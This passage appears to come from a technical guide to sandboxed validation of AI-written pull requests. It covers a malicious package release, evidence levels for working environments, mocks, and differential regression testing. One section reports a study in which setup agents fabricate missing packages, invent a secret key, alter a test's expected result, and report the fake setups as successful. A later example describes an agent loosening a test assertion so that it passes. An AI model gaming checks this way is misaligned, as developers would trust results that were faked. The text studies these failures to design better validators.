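Most of the measures described above would have limited the damage. Turning off install scripts would have done nothing, because the stealer ran when Python started. A lock file that specified version 1.26.0 would have kept the malicious versions out. A rule against installing any release less than a day old would also have worked, because PyPI removed both versions within about half an hour. A restricted network would have stopped the theft even after installation, because the stealer sent its data to one fixed address at webhook.site, a public service for inspecting web requests, and had no fallback. A validator that records blocked connections could also have shown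 the author that a test run had tried to contact an unfamiliar server.

The attacker's choice of webhook.site also limited the theft. Wiz confirmed that the attacker was using the free tier and that the service had captured at most 50 requests, though each could contain working credentials for several systems. How the attacker published the package remains unconfirmed. The project's code repository has no release matching 1.26.1, which suggests that someone built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly.

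Microsoft advises rebuilding affected environments and replacing any credentials that may have leaked, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026). Uninstalling the package with pip is a poor substitute because pip is a Python program, so running it starts the stealer again. A team that uses disposable sandboxes will already have deleted the infected environment, unless it saved an image during those 41 minutes and has been creating new sandboxes from it.

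### How to tell whether the environment works

A safe installation may still not work. Test results are meaningful only if the shop in the sandbox is complete enough, so the validator needs evidence that it is. Some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others.

| Evidence | What it looks like for the shop | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The packages install | The installer finishes without an error | A package may be the wrong one or fail to load |
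| The imports resolve | The checkout code loads its payment library | The library may fail when the shop calls it |
| The test tool finds the tests | It lists the checkout tests | No test has run |
| The tests run | The coupon tests finish | They may avoid the database or the payment library |
| The main program runs | The shop starts and a customer can check out | Parts that nobody tried may be broken |

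Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HerAgent*, use three of these levels, which they call installability, testability and runnability. They define success at each level by whether a command finishes with exit code 0, the number by which a program signals that it ended normally:

level reached = at least one of the level's commands exits with 0

This is a lenient rule. Li and colleagues count a command that prints a program's version number as a test command, so an environment could reach the second level without running a single real test. Zhou and colleagues set a stricter condition. They first collect everything the project claims to support, including its tests and the commands in its documentation. Then:

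environment valid = it can be reproduced, and no supported command fails because of the setup

A test may also fail because of a bug in the project, which installing more packages won't fix. The stricter rule therefore requires someone to decide what caused each failure. In SetupX, one AI agent looks for faults in the finished environment, and a second agent checks each reported fault by running commands.

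Weak checks can greatly overstate how many environments work. Zhou and colleagues examined environments that several tools had built for 100 Python projects. For the tool from the EnvBench benchmark, 90% of the projects passed a static check, which looks for missing imports by reading the code without running it. When the checking agent imported the main dependencies inside the container, only 38% passed. An installed package can still fail to load, for example because it needs a system library that is missing. For three specialised setup tools, success rates were 23 to 52 percentage points higher by each tool's own standard than under the independent check.

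Pan and colleagues measured the next gap, between finding tests and passing them. Claude Code produced environments in which the test tool could find the tests for 71.5% of their 200 projects. On average, 50.3% of a project's tests passed. For Graph2Env the figures were 81.0% and 59.3%. The researchers calculated the second figure for each project as follows:

score = min(tests passed, D) / D

D is the number of tests the tool should find in a working environment. To fix D beforehand, a stronger model set up each project up to three times, and the largest stable count was kept. Without a fixed D, an environment that loads only half the test files could score 100% if all the tests in those files passed. A validator can guard against the same mistake by comparing the number of tests it finds with the number in the project's last successful CI run.

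Most of the tests that still failed in Graph2Env's environments needed something beyond packages. About 56% of the failures were of a type that mainly occurs when a service such as a database isn't running, and another 22% were of a type that occurs when a setting is missing. The tool can list tests without starting any services, so these problems appear only when the tests run. For the shop, it could list every checkout test while the product database was switched off.

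Exit codes can wrongly suggest that a setup failed or succeeded. A test run that finishes with one real failure normally returns an error code even though the environment works, and a script may return 0 after skipping every test. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to judge from the logs whether the tests ran to completion. By this measure, its agent set up 75% of 112 projects in nine programming languages.

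These success rates are hard to compare. SetupX scored 92% in its creators' evaluation, but when Pan and colleagues ran it on their projects, the test tool could find the tests in only 52.5% of them. Pan's team had deliberately favoured projects that were difficult to set up, used a different model and rebuilt every environment from its recipe. A team that wants to know how well an agent will handle its own software has to try the agent on that software.

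Agents also tend to stop too early. Matter cites results from DeployBench, a benchmark in which agents set up the software from a research paper and a hidden program then checks whether one of the paper's experiments runs. Of 181 failures, 102 occurred because the agent ran an insufficient check and decided it had finished. This is a good reason to have the validator's fixed program rather than the agent decide when setup is complete.

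### Agents that invent a missing package

Suppose the shop's payment company supplies its Python library only through a private server, and the sandbox doesn't have the server's password. The setup agent has to get the tests to pass. It can report that it couldn't get the library, or it can write a small package with the same name, whose payment function always returns "accepted". With the substitute package, the imports work, the tests pass and the shop even starts.

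Matter, a student at Uppsala University, tested how often this happens. He built small projects that each needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. For instance, one package was on a private, password-protected server, and another was available only inside a company's network. The tests could pass only if the agent fabricated a replacement or changed the tests, so a passing run meant it had done at least one of these.

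With SetupX and the model Qwen3.5 Plus, the agent fabricated the package in all 16 runs. Matter then added a rule to the prompt that prohibited writing a replacement and told the agent to report that it couldn't configure the environment. The agent still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs. Putting the rule in the project's documentation had less effect, partly because many agents never opened the file. Agents fabricated the package in 21 of those 24 runs.

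Some agents mentioned the rule and broke it in the same step. One noted that it wasn't allowed to imitate a missing package, then created an imitation anyway, explaining, "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround." The logs don't prove that this explanation was the real cause of its behaviour, but they show that the agent had seen the rule.

When Matter removed publicly available components from three real projects, SetupX found and restored the originals rather than fabricating replacements. In a fourth project, he added a test that needed a secret key. SetupX searched for the key, tried to guess it, then invented one and wrote a package that returned it. It also changed the test's expected result to match. The setup agent had thus made the expected result depend on the code before any checking of the change could begin.

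SetupX and Repo2Run mostly reported the fabricated setups as successful. SetupX did so despite having separate checking agents, which shows that an independent check can miss a fake if it mainly verifies that imports and tests work.

Matter then built a simpler agent to find out what would prevent fabrication. He tested it with two models on two projects that were impossible to set up. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16, in which the tests passed because the agent had cheated.

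| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating, and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with a specific ban on replacement packages | 2 | 0 |
| A specific ban in the prompt, without the reporting tool | 3 | 0 |
| A specific ban in the prompt, and a reporting tool that ended the run | 0 | 0 |

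The reporting tool had no effect on its own, and neither model used it. A specific ban in the prompt worked much better, but it left Qwen with no good way to finish. With the ban, in the 13 runs where Qwen didn't cheat, it kept trying until it reached the 60-step limit. When Qwen could also end the run by reporting the problem, it did so in 15 of 16 runs. This didn't make it too cautious, since it still set up a third project, where setup was possible, in every run.

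Zero in 16 is encouraging but doesn't show that the problem is gone. If the agent still cheated in one run out of six, about one batch of 16 in twenty would contain no cheating. This part of the study also covers only two models and two kinds of missing package. Its most useful finding for people who build validators may be how much the software around the model mattered. When Matter added the same instructions and a reporting command to Repo2Run, all 16 runs still cheated. The number fell to zero only after he also turned the agent's actions into proper tool calls, replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests, and removed a reminder to pass them that appeared after every step.

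A validator should check the result of setup where it can, rather than rely only on the instructions given to the agent. It can compare the project's files before and after setup to detect changed tests. It can also discard the agent's container and use a program the agent can't alter to reinstall everything in a new container from a lock file with hashes. A package the agent wrote itself won't match the recorded hash.

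Replacing the payment library can be legitimate. Testers do it with mocks, but they choose what to replace and know that the real library didn't run. If an agent replaces the library without saying so, the author believes that the real one ran. The real library might reject the 3,899.7 cents that a 10% discount can produce, while the agent's version accepts any number.

### Making "could not run" a separate verdict

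If the sandbox can't get the payment library, the coupon code has neither passed nor failed. The validator needs a third verdict, "could not run", similar to the separate results that QA.tech and CodeRabbit Verify already report. The setup agent also needs a tool for reporting the problem and ending the run, because an agent that can end only with a pass or a failure has a reason to fabricate the library.

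The verdict should apply only when the environment is at fault. If the head version won't start, the validator can try to start the base version in an identical sandbox. If the base shop starts but the head version stops because it imports a coupon library that the coding agent never added to the package list, the validator should report a fault in the change. If neither version can get the payment library, the change probably isn't responsible. A second attempt is worthwhile before reporting either result, in case the registry was briefly unavailable.

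Teams also have to decide what happens to a pull request when the result is "could not run". If it merges automatically, untested code gets through whenever the sandbox breaks, and a coding agent could benefit from breaking it. If it is always blocked, one unreliable package server can stop all merges. A sensible default is to hold the pull request until a person has read the reason and decided whether to fix the environment or accept the risk.

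To make that decision, the author needs to know how far the run got. For the coupon change, the report might state that the public packages installed and the test tool found all the expected tests, but that the private server rejected the request for the payment library, so no checkout took place. It should include the command that failed and its error message. The author could then make the library available through a read-only copy of the private server, or agree to a mock that the report clearly identifies.

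## Replacing real inputs and services with mocks

The payment library is one of several things a validator has to replace before it can run the checkout. Using real customer accounts would expose names and addresses to unreviewed code in the sandbox, and tests that write to the live database could corrupt the shop's orders. The validator also has to replace the clock. If SAVE10 expires at the end of December, a test that reads the real time passes on 31 December and fails the next day, although nobody has changed the code.

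Validators replace real inputs and services with mocks, and other companies' services nearly always need one. In *Larger Testing*, a chapter on testing at Google, Graves advises against automated tests that call another company's real service, because the company may charge for the traffic or have no shared environment for testing.

A mock should still be the second choice. In *Test Doubles*, a chapter of the same book, Trenk and Bly prefer the real component whenever it is fast, is easy to set up and gives the same result every time. The shop's own code for adding up money meets these conditions, and its database may too if the validator starts a fresh copy and fills it with invented products. Greptile takes this approach with TREX, which according to Mehrotra runs "actual services with actual dependencies". Greptile's *Changelog* (2026) lists the setup script and network access among the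 settings for each repository, so the customer decides how much of the real system TREX runs.

### Kinds of stand-in

Suppose the shop keeps its coupon codes with an outside promotions company. The checkout sends the code SAVE10 to that company's service, which returns the discount amount. The validator then has to mock this service as well as the payment company's.

A stub returns a fixed answer, such as "10% off" whenever the checkout looks up SAVE10. It is the right choice when a test needs a particular situation, especially one that is hard to cause on purpose, such as a declined card. But a stub doesn't store data, so if the shop saves an order to a stubbed database and then tries to read it back, the order isn't there.

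Some mocks also check how the program called them. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a payment service times out on the first call and accepts the payment on the second. The correct program stops there. A faulty version calls the service a third time and still reports success, so a test that checks only the result passes. A mock that requires exactly two calls exposes the fault, which could otherwise charge a customer twice.

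Checking that the program made a call makes sense when the call changes something outside the program, such as charging a card or sending an email, and the test has no better way to see the effect. Trenk and Bly warn that such a check shows only that the program requested the payment, not that the payment went through. Tests that check every call also break whenever someone reorganises the code, even if customers would notice no difference.

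A fake is a simplified, working version of a real component. A fake payment service could keep a list of charges in memory, so that a test can complete a checkout and then look up the amount. Fakes suit features whose steps depend on one another, such as a coupon that each customer may use once. Trenk and Bly recommend them over stubs and call checks when the real component isn't practical, but fakes take more work. The Clean Code Blog (2014) gives the example of a fake login service that admits anyone named Bob, and warns that fakes can become extremely complicated.

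Developers can also record the traffic between the program and the real service, then replay the replies in later tests. This works well for a complicated service that someone can safely call at least once, because the recording contains real formats, including details nobody would think to invent. Graves reports that Google runs large tests continuously after changes merge and records their traffic to outside services, then replays it in smaller tests before the next merge.

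Recordings are least useful for new features. The base version of the shop never sent a coupon request, so no recording contains a reply about SAVE10. When the new code sends one, a replay tool can either stop or guess at a reply. *NovaFabric* (2026), which replays the runs of AI agents, stops with an error by default if a run departs from its recording. In its permissive mode, the run continues, and calls to AI models that the tool can't replay go to the real provider. A payment mock should never have such a mode.

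Other tools make an informed guess at the reply to a new request. *Opaque Service Virtualisation* (Versteeg, Grundy and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool meant to improve on simple replay without requiring the deep knowledge of a service that a hand-built model needs. The tool finds the recorded request most similar to the new one and adapts its reply, as *Mining Service Behavior for Stateful Service Emulation* (2025) explains. This could be a problem for the shop, because SAVE99 doesn't exist but looks so much like SAVE10 that the tool might return a discount.

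The validator also needs input data, such as customers, addresses and carts. A language model can generate it from a description of the database, which avoids exposing anyone's private details and makes it easy to try many cases. However, the data has to be consistent with the other mocks. *Independent Test Generation for RESTful APIs* (2025) notes that a model can invent any number of valid customer IDs but is very unlikely to match the one in the mock database. Its tool, TECTON, therefore includes the mock data in the model's instructions. Invented data also tends to reflect the assumptions of whoever invented it. Copies of live data are more realistic, but a team would have to remove private details first.

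Programmers use the names for stand-ins inconsistently. *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies* lists the conflicting definitions, and what one writer calls a stub, another calls a fake or dummy. Many people call every stand-in a mock, so a validator's report should describe what each stand-in did.

### What a passing test with a mock shows

Suppose the author has confirmed that the 10% applies to shipping too. A test puts 8,000 cents of goods in the cart, which makes 9,000 with shipping, and a stub returns `{"percent": 10}` for SAVE10. The coding agent has written the checkout to calculate:

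total = 9,000 × (100 − percent) / 100 = 8,100

The test expects 8,100 and passes, which shows that the checkout charges the right total if the real promotions service behaves like the stub. The two only have to match in whatever the checkout relies on during that test.

The real service returns `{"discount": 0.10}`. The checkout looks for a field called "percent", finds none and crashes, so customers who enter SAVE10 can't pay. The coding agent guessed the format and used the same guess in both the checkout and the stub. Fifty more tests with other carts would also pass, and a browser agent in the sandbox would also see a total of 8,100, because they would all use the same stub.

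Someone might fix the crash by changing only the field's name. The checkout would then treat 0.10 as a percentage, take only 0.1% off the price, and charge 8,991 cents. This mistake is harder to notice than the crash because customers can still pay.

The risk grows with the number of mocks. If each mock has probability *p* of matching the real component where it matters, and the mismatches are independent, then for *n* mocks:

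chance of at least one mismatch = 1 − pⁿ

Graves applies this reasoning to two very poor mocks, each 10% accurate, and gets a 99% chance of a bug. Even with five mocks that are each 95% likely to match, the chance of at least one mismatch is about 23%. Nobody knows the real value of *p* for a particular mock, but the formula shows why a test that replaces five services deserves less trust than one that replaces a single service.

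### How mocks and real services come apart

A wrong format is only one kind of mismatch. The table gives some others that could affect the shop.

| What differs | The mock | The real service | Result for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Always returns a discount | Returns an error for an expired code | The checkout crashes on old codes |
| Delay | Replies immediately | Sometimes takes 20 seconds | The page seems frozen and some people pay twice |
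| Permissions | Accepts every request | Rejects the shop's key, which has no access to coupons | No coupon works |
| Memory | Accepts SAVE10 every time | Accepts it once per customer | A returning customer sees a discount and then loses it |
| Age | Replays replies recorded in March | Has used a new format since June | Coupons stop working although the tests still pass |

These mismatches are common partly because the person or agent who writes a mock usually didn't write the real service. Graves notes that they may misunderstand from the start how the service behaves. If the service changes later, its developers may not know that the mock exists, and nothing prompts anyone to update it.

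A mock can also replace the code that the test is supposed to check. Suppose the coding agent writes a function that calculates the discount, then a test that replaces this function with a stub returning 900 cents. The test checks only that 9,000 minus 900 is 8,100, so it would pass even if the real function were empty. A testing book from O'Reilly calls this a "stubject", a stub of the test's own subject. A more realistic stub wouldn't help, because the test still wouldn't run the real function. A validator can catch many such cases by reporting changed lines that no test executed.

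### How often coding agents add mocks

Coding agents have a reason to use mocks heavily, because a test with mocks is easier to get running. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) measured how often they do so, using 1,254,878 commits (saved steps in a project's history) from 2025. The commits came from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories, and 48,563 named a coding agent as author or co-author. Hora and Robbes detected mocks by looking for new names in the test code that contained words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake".

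| Measure | Coding agents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that add or change tests | 23% | 13% |
| Test commits that add mocks | 36% | 26% |
| The same, median in 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits | 36% | 28% |
| The same, median in 282 repositories with 10–49 agent commits | 27% | 24% |

The paper's abstract presents the 36% and 26% as shares of all commits, but its tables show that they are shares of the commits that touch tests. The comparisons within repositories are more informative, because some projects need more mocks than others. In these comparisons, the researchers classed the difference as small where agents were very active and negligible where agents were less active.

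The study measures how common mocks are, not how much harm they do. A commit with one new mock counts the same as a commit with fifty, and a sensible mock of a payment company's service counts the same as a stub of the code under test. Some projects ask for mocks. For example, the home automation project Home Assistant tells agents to mock outside services, and its main repository had 61 agent commits that added mocks. The "others" may also include people who used AI without crediting it, which would make any difference between them and the agents look smaller.

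Google's experience with tests that people wrote offers some evidence that heavy use of mocks is harmful. Trenk and Bly report that when tools for creating mocks first reached Google, engineers used them everywhere. After several years, the engineers found that the resulting tests needed constant maintenance and rarely caught bugs, and many now avoid those tools. This is one company's experience, but coding agents can produce the same kind of test much faster.

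To assess the quality of AI-written mocks, Ning and colleagues removed the mocks from 165 sets of tests for Java and Python projects and asked six models and three coding agents to write the mocks again. They also removed the mocked components' code from the agents' workspaces, so the agents had to work out how the components behaved from the code that used them. The coupon agent had to do the same for the promotions service.

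The agents could run and repair their tests, which helped the tests pass. On the Java tasks, DeepSeek-v4-pro passed 44% of the tests by itself and 71–89% as part of an agent. The mocks didn't improve to the same extent. Ning and colleagues used F1 to score how closely the mocks matched the originals. F1 combines the share of generated items that were right with the share of original items that the model reproduced. For Python stubs, the models averaged 68% on their own and the agents 49%. For Java stubs, the agents did slightly better, 69% against 62%. Doubling the agents' time limit from five minutes to ten raised the pass rate above 90% in both languages but didn't bring the mocks closer to the originals.

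The stubs' return values were the weakest part. The calling code shows a model the name of the function it has to replace, but usually not what that function returns, and error messages from failed tests rarely show this either. A made-up value such as `{"percent": 10}` can therefore end up in a test.

Repairing a test can also weaken it. In a task from Zipkin, a tool that traces requests through software, the original test required exactly two calls to a function. Claude Code first wrote a test that required one call. When that test failed, the agent changed the requirement to "at least once". The new test passes but can't detect a third call. A similar check on the shop's payment mock would accept a checkout that charges the customer twice.

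Ning and colleagues then introduced faults into the way the programs called other components, and kept only the faults that the original tests caught by checking those calls. The AI-written tests that passed on the correct code caught on average 71% of these faults in Java and 86% in Python. All these scores measure the AI's mocks against mocks that people wrote, so some harmless differences count as errors. The scores also don't measure whether either set of mocks matches the real component.

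### Keeping mocks in step with the real service

The most direct remedy is to send the same requests to the mock and the real service and compare the replies. For the coupon change, requests with SAVE10, an expired code and a code that doesn't exist would cover a lot. The SAVE10 request alone would reveal both the wrong field name and the wrong scale. The promotions company can change its service without anyone opening a pull request at the shop, so the comparison should also run on a schedule, perhaps every night. It takes some time and requires access to the real service, but the other tests can keep using the mock.

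Tools such as Pact can turn a mock's prepared requests and replies into tests that the service's owner runs. That works well between two teams in one company, but a large promotions company may not run tests for a small shop. If the real component's code is available, a language model can help write the tests. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) describes MockMill, a tool that reads existing mocks and generates tests for the components they replace. In one example, a model without information from the mocks tested only the simplest way to fetch records from a component. MockMill's test also covered fetching them page by page, because an existing mock showed that the program did this. MockMill is meant to test more of the real code, but a failure could also reveal that a mock's assumptions are wrong.

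A fake from the service's owner is usually more reliable than one from its users, because the owner knows when the service changes. Trenk and Bly recommend that the owner maintain the fake and run the same tests on it and the real service. They consider this worthwhile for a service with hundreds of users but perhaps not for one with a handful. If the owner won't provide a fake, a team that uses the service can put all its calls to the service in one small piece of code and write a fake for that piece. The fake should raise an error when it receives a request it doesn't support, because a plausible default reply would hide the missing support.

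A few tests should use the real service through a test account, if the company offers one. A single checkout with SAVE10 would have crashed immediately. These tests are slower than tests with mocks and fail when the service is down, so it makes sense to run them only on changes that affect coupons or payments. The sandbox's rules also need an exception that gives the tests access to one outside address and a key that works only for the test account and can't move real money. A test account may still have different permissions from the shop's live account, so these tests reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it.

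The cheapest remedy is to list every mock in the validator's report, including any package that the setup agent invented because it couldn't install the real one. For the coupon change, the list might look like this:

| Replaced | Stand-in | Where its behaviour comes from | Last comparison with the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotions service | Stub | The coding agent's guess | Never |
| Payment service | Fake | The payment company | Last night |
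| Customer data | Generated records | The database's description | Not applicable |
| Clock | Fixed at noon on 1 December | The validator's settings | Not applicable |

The list shows the author that every coupon result depends on an unchecked guess, but it doesn't make any mock more accurate. One request to the promotions company's test account would reveal the mistake.

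## Finding regressions by running the old and new versions

A validator can run the base version to get the expected result for anything the coupon change shouldn't affect. Suppose it puts 12,000 cents of goods in the cart, enters no coupon and checks out in both versions. The base version charges 12,000 cents, because orders of 10,000 or more ship free. The head version charges 13,000, because the coding agent left out the free-shipping rule when it rewrote the calculation of the total to add coupons. The tests in the pull request still pass because none of them uses such a large cart.

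Running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the results is a form of differential testing, which testers first used on separately written programs that should agree, such as two compilers for the same language. It suits pull requests because nobody has to work out the right total beforehand, or even remember that the free-shipping rule exists.

### Comparing the versions step by step

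The validator first builds the two versions in separate sandboxes. Apart from the change itself, the sandboxes should match, including their package versions and memory limits. Otherwise the validator may find differences that the change didn't cause. If the pull request updates a package, that update is part of the change and belongs only in the head sandbox.

Both versions then receive the same inputs from the same starting state. Each version of the shop needs its own copy of the database, a clock fixed at the same time, and the same replies from the mocks. If they shared a database, the base version could sell the last item in stock, and the head version would then reject the order.

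Next, the validator compares the results. Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, give an exact rule for Python programs. Two versions behave differently on a test if:

- only one of them raises an error;
- both raise errors, but of different types; or
- neither raises an error, but their outputs differ.

The output here is mostly what the test prints. A shop also has side effects, such as saved orders and payments, and the validator should compare those too. Both versions might display a total of 12,000 cents while the head version sends the payment mock a charge for 13,000. A slowdown can also be a regression. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called ORION that reports a regression if the head version takes at least twice as long, unless the slowdown was intended or came from the test machine.

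Some differences are random. Order numbers and timestamps, for example, may change on every run, so the validator has to fix or remove them before comparing outputs. It then repeats the test to find other randomness. Suppose a test prints one of two values at random in both versions, each half the time. The outputs will differ in half of all first runs. If the validator only checks that they differ again in a second run, half of those false differences will remain. Hu and colleagues more strictly require each version to repeat its own first result, which would leave only a quarter of the false differences. More repeats would remove more of them but take more time.

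Finally, the validator shortens the case so that a person can understand it quickly. Testora, the tool presented in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025), does this by removing lines from the end of a test, one at a time, for as long as the outputs still differ. For the shop, this would remove any steps after the wrong total appears. It would keep unnecessary early steps, such as browsing other products, so a validator that tests long browser journeys should try removing those too.

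### What each combination of results means

A validator can also run tests that have an expected result, so that each version passes or fails. Sometimes a test won't build on one version, for example because it calls a function that exists only in the other. The table is based on Harman and colleagues' analysis of the possible combinations of results across the two versions.

| Base version | Head version | Likely meaning | What else it could mean | What to do |
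|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The change kept this behaviour | Both versions have the same bug | Keep the test |
| Passes | Fails | The change broke something | The author wanted the new behaviour, or the test is wrong | Report it |
| Fails | Passes | The change fixed or added something | The test accepts a new mistake | Keep the test |
| Doesn't build | Passes | The new feature does what the test expects | The test expects the wrong result | Keep the test |
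| Doesn't build | Fails | The new feature has a bug | The test expects the wrong result | Report it |
| Passes or fails | Doesn't build | The change removed something the test uses | The removal was an accident | Tell the author |
| Fails | Fails | The test is faulty | Both versions have the same bug | Usually discard the test |

A test that passes on the base version and fails on the head version is a catching test. It proves that some behaviour changed, but not that the change was a mistake. If the author had asked the coding agent to end free shipping, the same two totals, 12,000 and 13,000, would show that the agent had succeeded. The base version may also have been wrong, in which case the test fails because the pull request fixed a bug.

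Most pull requests are meant to change behaviour, so a validator that reported every difference as a regression would mostly raise false alarms. It needs some evidence of what the author intended. Harman and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak catch, any test that fails on the head version, from a strong catch, a test whose failure reveals a real fault. Plainer names are "candidate catch" for a test before someone has confirmed that its failure reveals a real fault, and "confirmed catch" for a test after that.

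### Judging a difference by the pull request's text

Testora takes that evidence from the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion. It finds the names of the changed functions, then prompts a language model for ten examples of normal use and ten unusual cases that might reveal a difference. It sends this prompt twice, once with the full diff and once with only the changes to the main source code, because slightly different prompts produce different tests. Testora runs the resulting tests, at most 40, on both versions.

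When a difference survives the repeats, Testora gives a model the test, both outputs, the pull request's text and the documentation of the functions involved. The model answers five questions, and Testora reports the difference only if the answers show that it:

1. is substantial, and not just a change in formatting or the wording of an error;
2. is unlikely to be random;
3. arises through functions meant for the library's users;
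4. comes from valid input; and
5. doesn't match what the developer was trying to do.

One pull request to SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, was described as adding "array API support" to a function that estimates entropy. Such a change concerns how the library handles different types of array internally, so it shouldn't affect the mathematics. But when Testora passed the function a list of 14 whole numbers, the old version returned 2.3588 and the new version returned 2.5285. SciPy's developers had already merged the pull request without noticing the difference. They later confirmed the bug and fixed it.

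Another SciPy pull request changed a result from 3.4076059644443806 to 3.40760596444438. Its description said it improved the function's precision, so Testora classified this difference as intended.

Pradel ran Testora on hundreds of pull requests from four popular Python libraries and found 19 regressions that the developers had merged. The developers had already fixed six. Pradel reported the other 13, and the developers confirmed 10. Several came from attempts to make code faster. In Keras, a machine-learning library, for example, a faster function for picking the most likely answers treated missing values as high probabilities. Testora also found 11 pull requests that had fixed a bug by accident, which developers may want to mention in their release notes.

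To measure how well the model judged differences, Pradel labelled 164 of them by hand and found that 25 were unintended. The model recognised about 15 of those 25, a recall of 60%. It also raised about 11 false alarms, so its precision was 58%, meaning that 58% of the differences it called unintended really were. When Pradel asked the model only whether each difference was intended, recall rose to 91% but precision fell to 24%. The extra questions therefore removed many false alarms but also made the model miss more real problems.

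Those results come from GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, and a current one may judge better. They also cover only differences that Testora had already found, so they don't show what share of all regressions it detects. Checking a pull request took 12.3 minutes on average, mostly to build the project and run the tests. The model cost $0.003 per pull request.

Testora would probably report the shop's lost free-shipping rule, since a request for coupon codes gives no reason to charge more to customers who don't use one. But if the coding agent had added "simplified the shipping calculation" to the pull request's description, the model might accept the higher total as intended, so the author's original request is a safer standard for judging the change.

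### Tests that are supposed to fail

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for failing tests, which most test generators discard. It runs overnight on the code changes that another system has rated most likely to cause serious failures.

Meta tried two methods. In the intent-aware method, the system prompts a model to identify the purpose of a change from its code, title and summary, then list ways an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong. For each risk, the system creates a mutant, which is a copy of the base version (the code before the change) with a matching fault added. It writes a test that passes on the base version and fails on the mutant, then runs that test on the head version (the code after the change). If the test fails there too, it is a candidate catch.

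For the coupon change, the model might list the risk that customers without a coupon pay a different price. One mutant could then drop the free-shipping rule. A test that checks that a 12,000-cent cart totals 12,000 cents would pass on the base version and fail on this mutant. The test would also fail on the head version, because the coding agent made the same mistake there.

The intent-unaware method, which Meta calls "dodgy diff", skips the list of risks. It treats the head version as a mutant and looks for any test whose result differs between the head and base versions. This is closer to plain differential testing, and it leaves all judgement about intent until later.

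Becker and colleagues compared these methods with Meta's existing test generators, which write tests for the base version without seeing the change.

| Method | Tests generated | Tests that were candidate catches | Changes with a candidate catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-aware | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| Intent-unaware | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary tests for the base version | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
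| Tests for the base version that detect a mutant | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The study covers 22,126 tests, but only 2,432 came from the two new methods. Thinking about intent seems to have helped more than seeing the change did. The intent-unaware method found candidates for 4.0% of changes, hardly more than the 3.6% for ordinary tests. Most candidates turned out to be false alarms, though, so these figures don't show which method finds the most bugs.

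### Filtering the candidates and asking the author

Meta used three automatic assessors to decide which candidates a person should review. One prompted a single language model to judge whether the failure was unexpected and used the model's confidence as a score. Another prompted several models to rate the likelihood as high, medium or low and took the median.

The third assessor uses fixed rules based on patterns that engineers noticed while examining 600 candidates. A broken mock, a crashed test runner or a test that requires an exact number of function calls suggests a false alarm. A true value that becomes false, or a list that becomes empty although no changed line directly affects it, suggests a real fault. Another warning sign is a change that should only add something but alters existing behaviour, as the coupon change did.

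The assessors reduced the number of candidates that people had to review by about 70%. The paper also reports that the language models were over 98% precise in identifying false alarms, but Becker and colleagues warn against giving this figure much weight, because nearly all the candidates were false alarms and a program that rejected every one would also score very highly. They believe the filter discarded no real faults, but they don't prove it.

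The three assessors agreed with each other hardly more often than they would have by chance. Becker and colleagues argue that this is because each picks up different evidence. Results for the intent-unaware method's candidates give this some support, since the assessors found likely faults more often in changes that engineers had rejected or abandoned than in those they had accepted. For the intent-aware method, most of the corresponding differences were too small to rule out chance.

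Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about promising candidates. Eight of the candidates were real faults, and four would have caused serious failures if they had reached users. That is a success rate of about one in five, after the assessors and people had filtered the candidates. The study can't show how many regressions the system missed.

Engineers said they could dismiss an intended change in a few minutes, which makes four false alarms for each real fault more acceptable than if each took an hour to debug. Each engineer received a short chat message that described the old and new behaviour and asked whether the change was expected. They had just worked on the code, so they didn't need to look at the test unless the change surprised them.

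An engineer can quickly say whether a condition that used to be true should now be false, but needs far longer to decide whether a large data structure should list some of its items in a new order. Meta's rules give a higher score to candidates that would be easy to dismiss, because the team can tolerate more false alarms of that kind.

The shop's validator could show the author this question: "A cart with 12,000 cents of goods and no coupon used to cost 12,000. It now costs 13,000. Did you mean to change this?" The author can answer without reading any code, which is especially useful when an AI wrote all of it. The same author might struggle to answer a question about an internal function, so the validator should describe differences as customers would see them wherever possible.

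### Choosing inputs that reveal a difference

If the validator tries only carts below 10,000 cents, both versions of the shop charge the same totals and the validator misses the lost rule. Much of the difficulty is finding inputs that reveal a difference. In Pradel's experiment, Testora found a difference in only 100 of 525 pull requests, and in none of the 160 from Keras. Some of the other pull requests probably had no visible effect, but in other cases the tests never reached the changed code.

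Many changed functions are internal, so users can reach them only through other functions. Hu and colleagues built DiffTestGen on top of Testora to deal with this. DiffTestGen traces the calls backwards from the changed function until it finds a function that users can call, then gives the model instructions for importing and using that function. After running the tests, it marks any changed lines they missed and prompts the model for more tests.

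When both tools used GPT-5 mini, DiffTestGen found differences in 350 of 439 pull requests and Testora found them in 251. When Testora was set to request 100 tests at a time instead of 20, it produced more than four times as many tests as DiffTestGen but still found differences in only 277 pull requests. For one Keras pull request, which changed a single line, every Testora test failed because it tried to import the function from the wrong place.

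DiffTestGen measures how much of the change its tests have run in both versions:

union coverage = (changed lines run in base + changed lines run in head) / (all changed lines in base + all changed lines in head)

Counting the base version matters when a change deletes something. Suppose the base shop calculates an order without a coupon like this:

```
shipping = 1000
if goods >= 10000:
    shipping = 0
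total = goods + shipping
```

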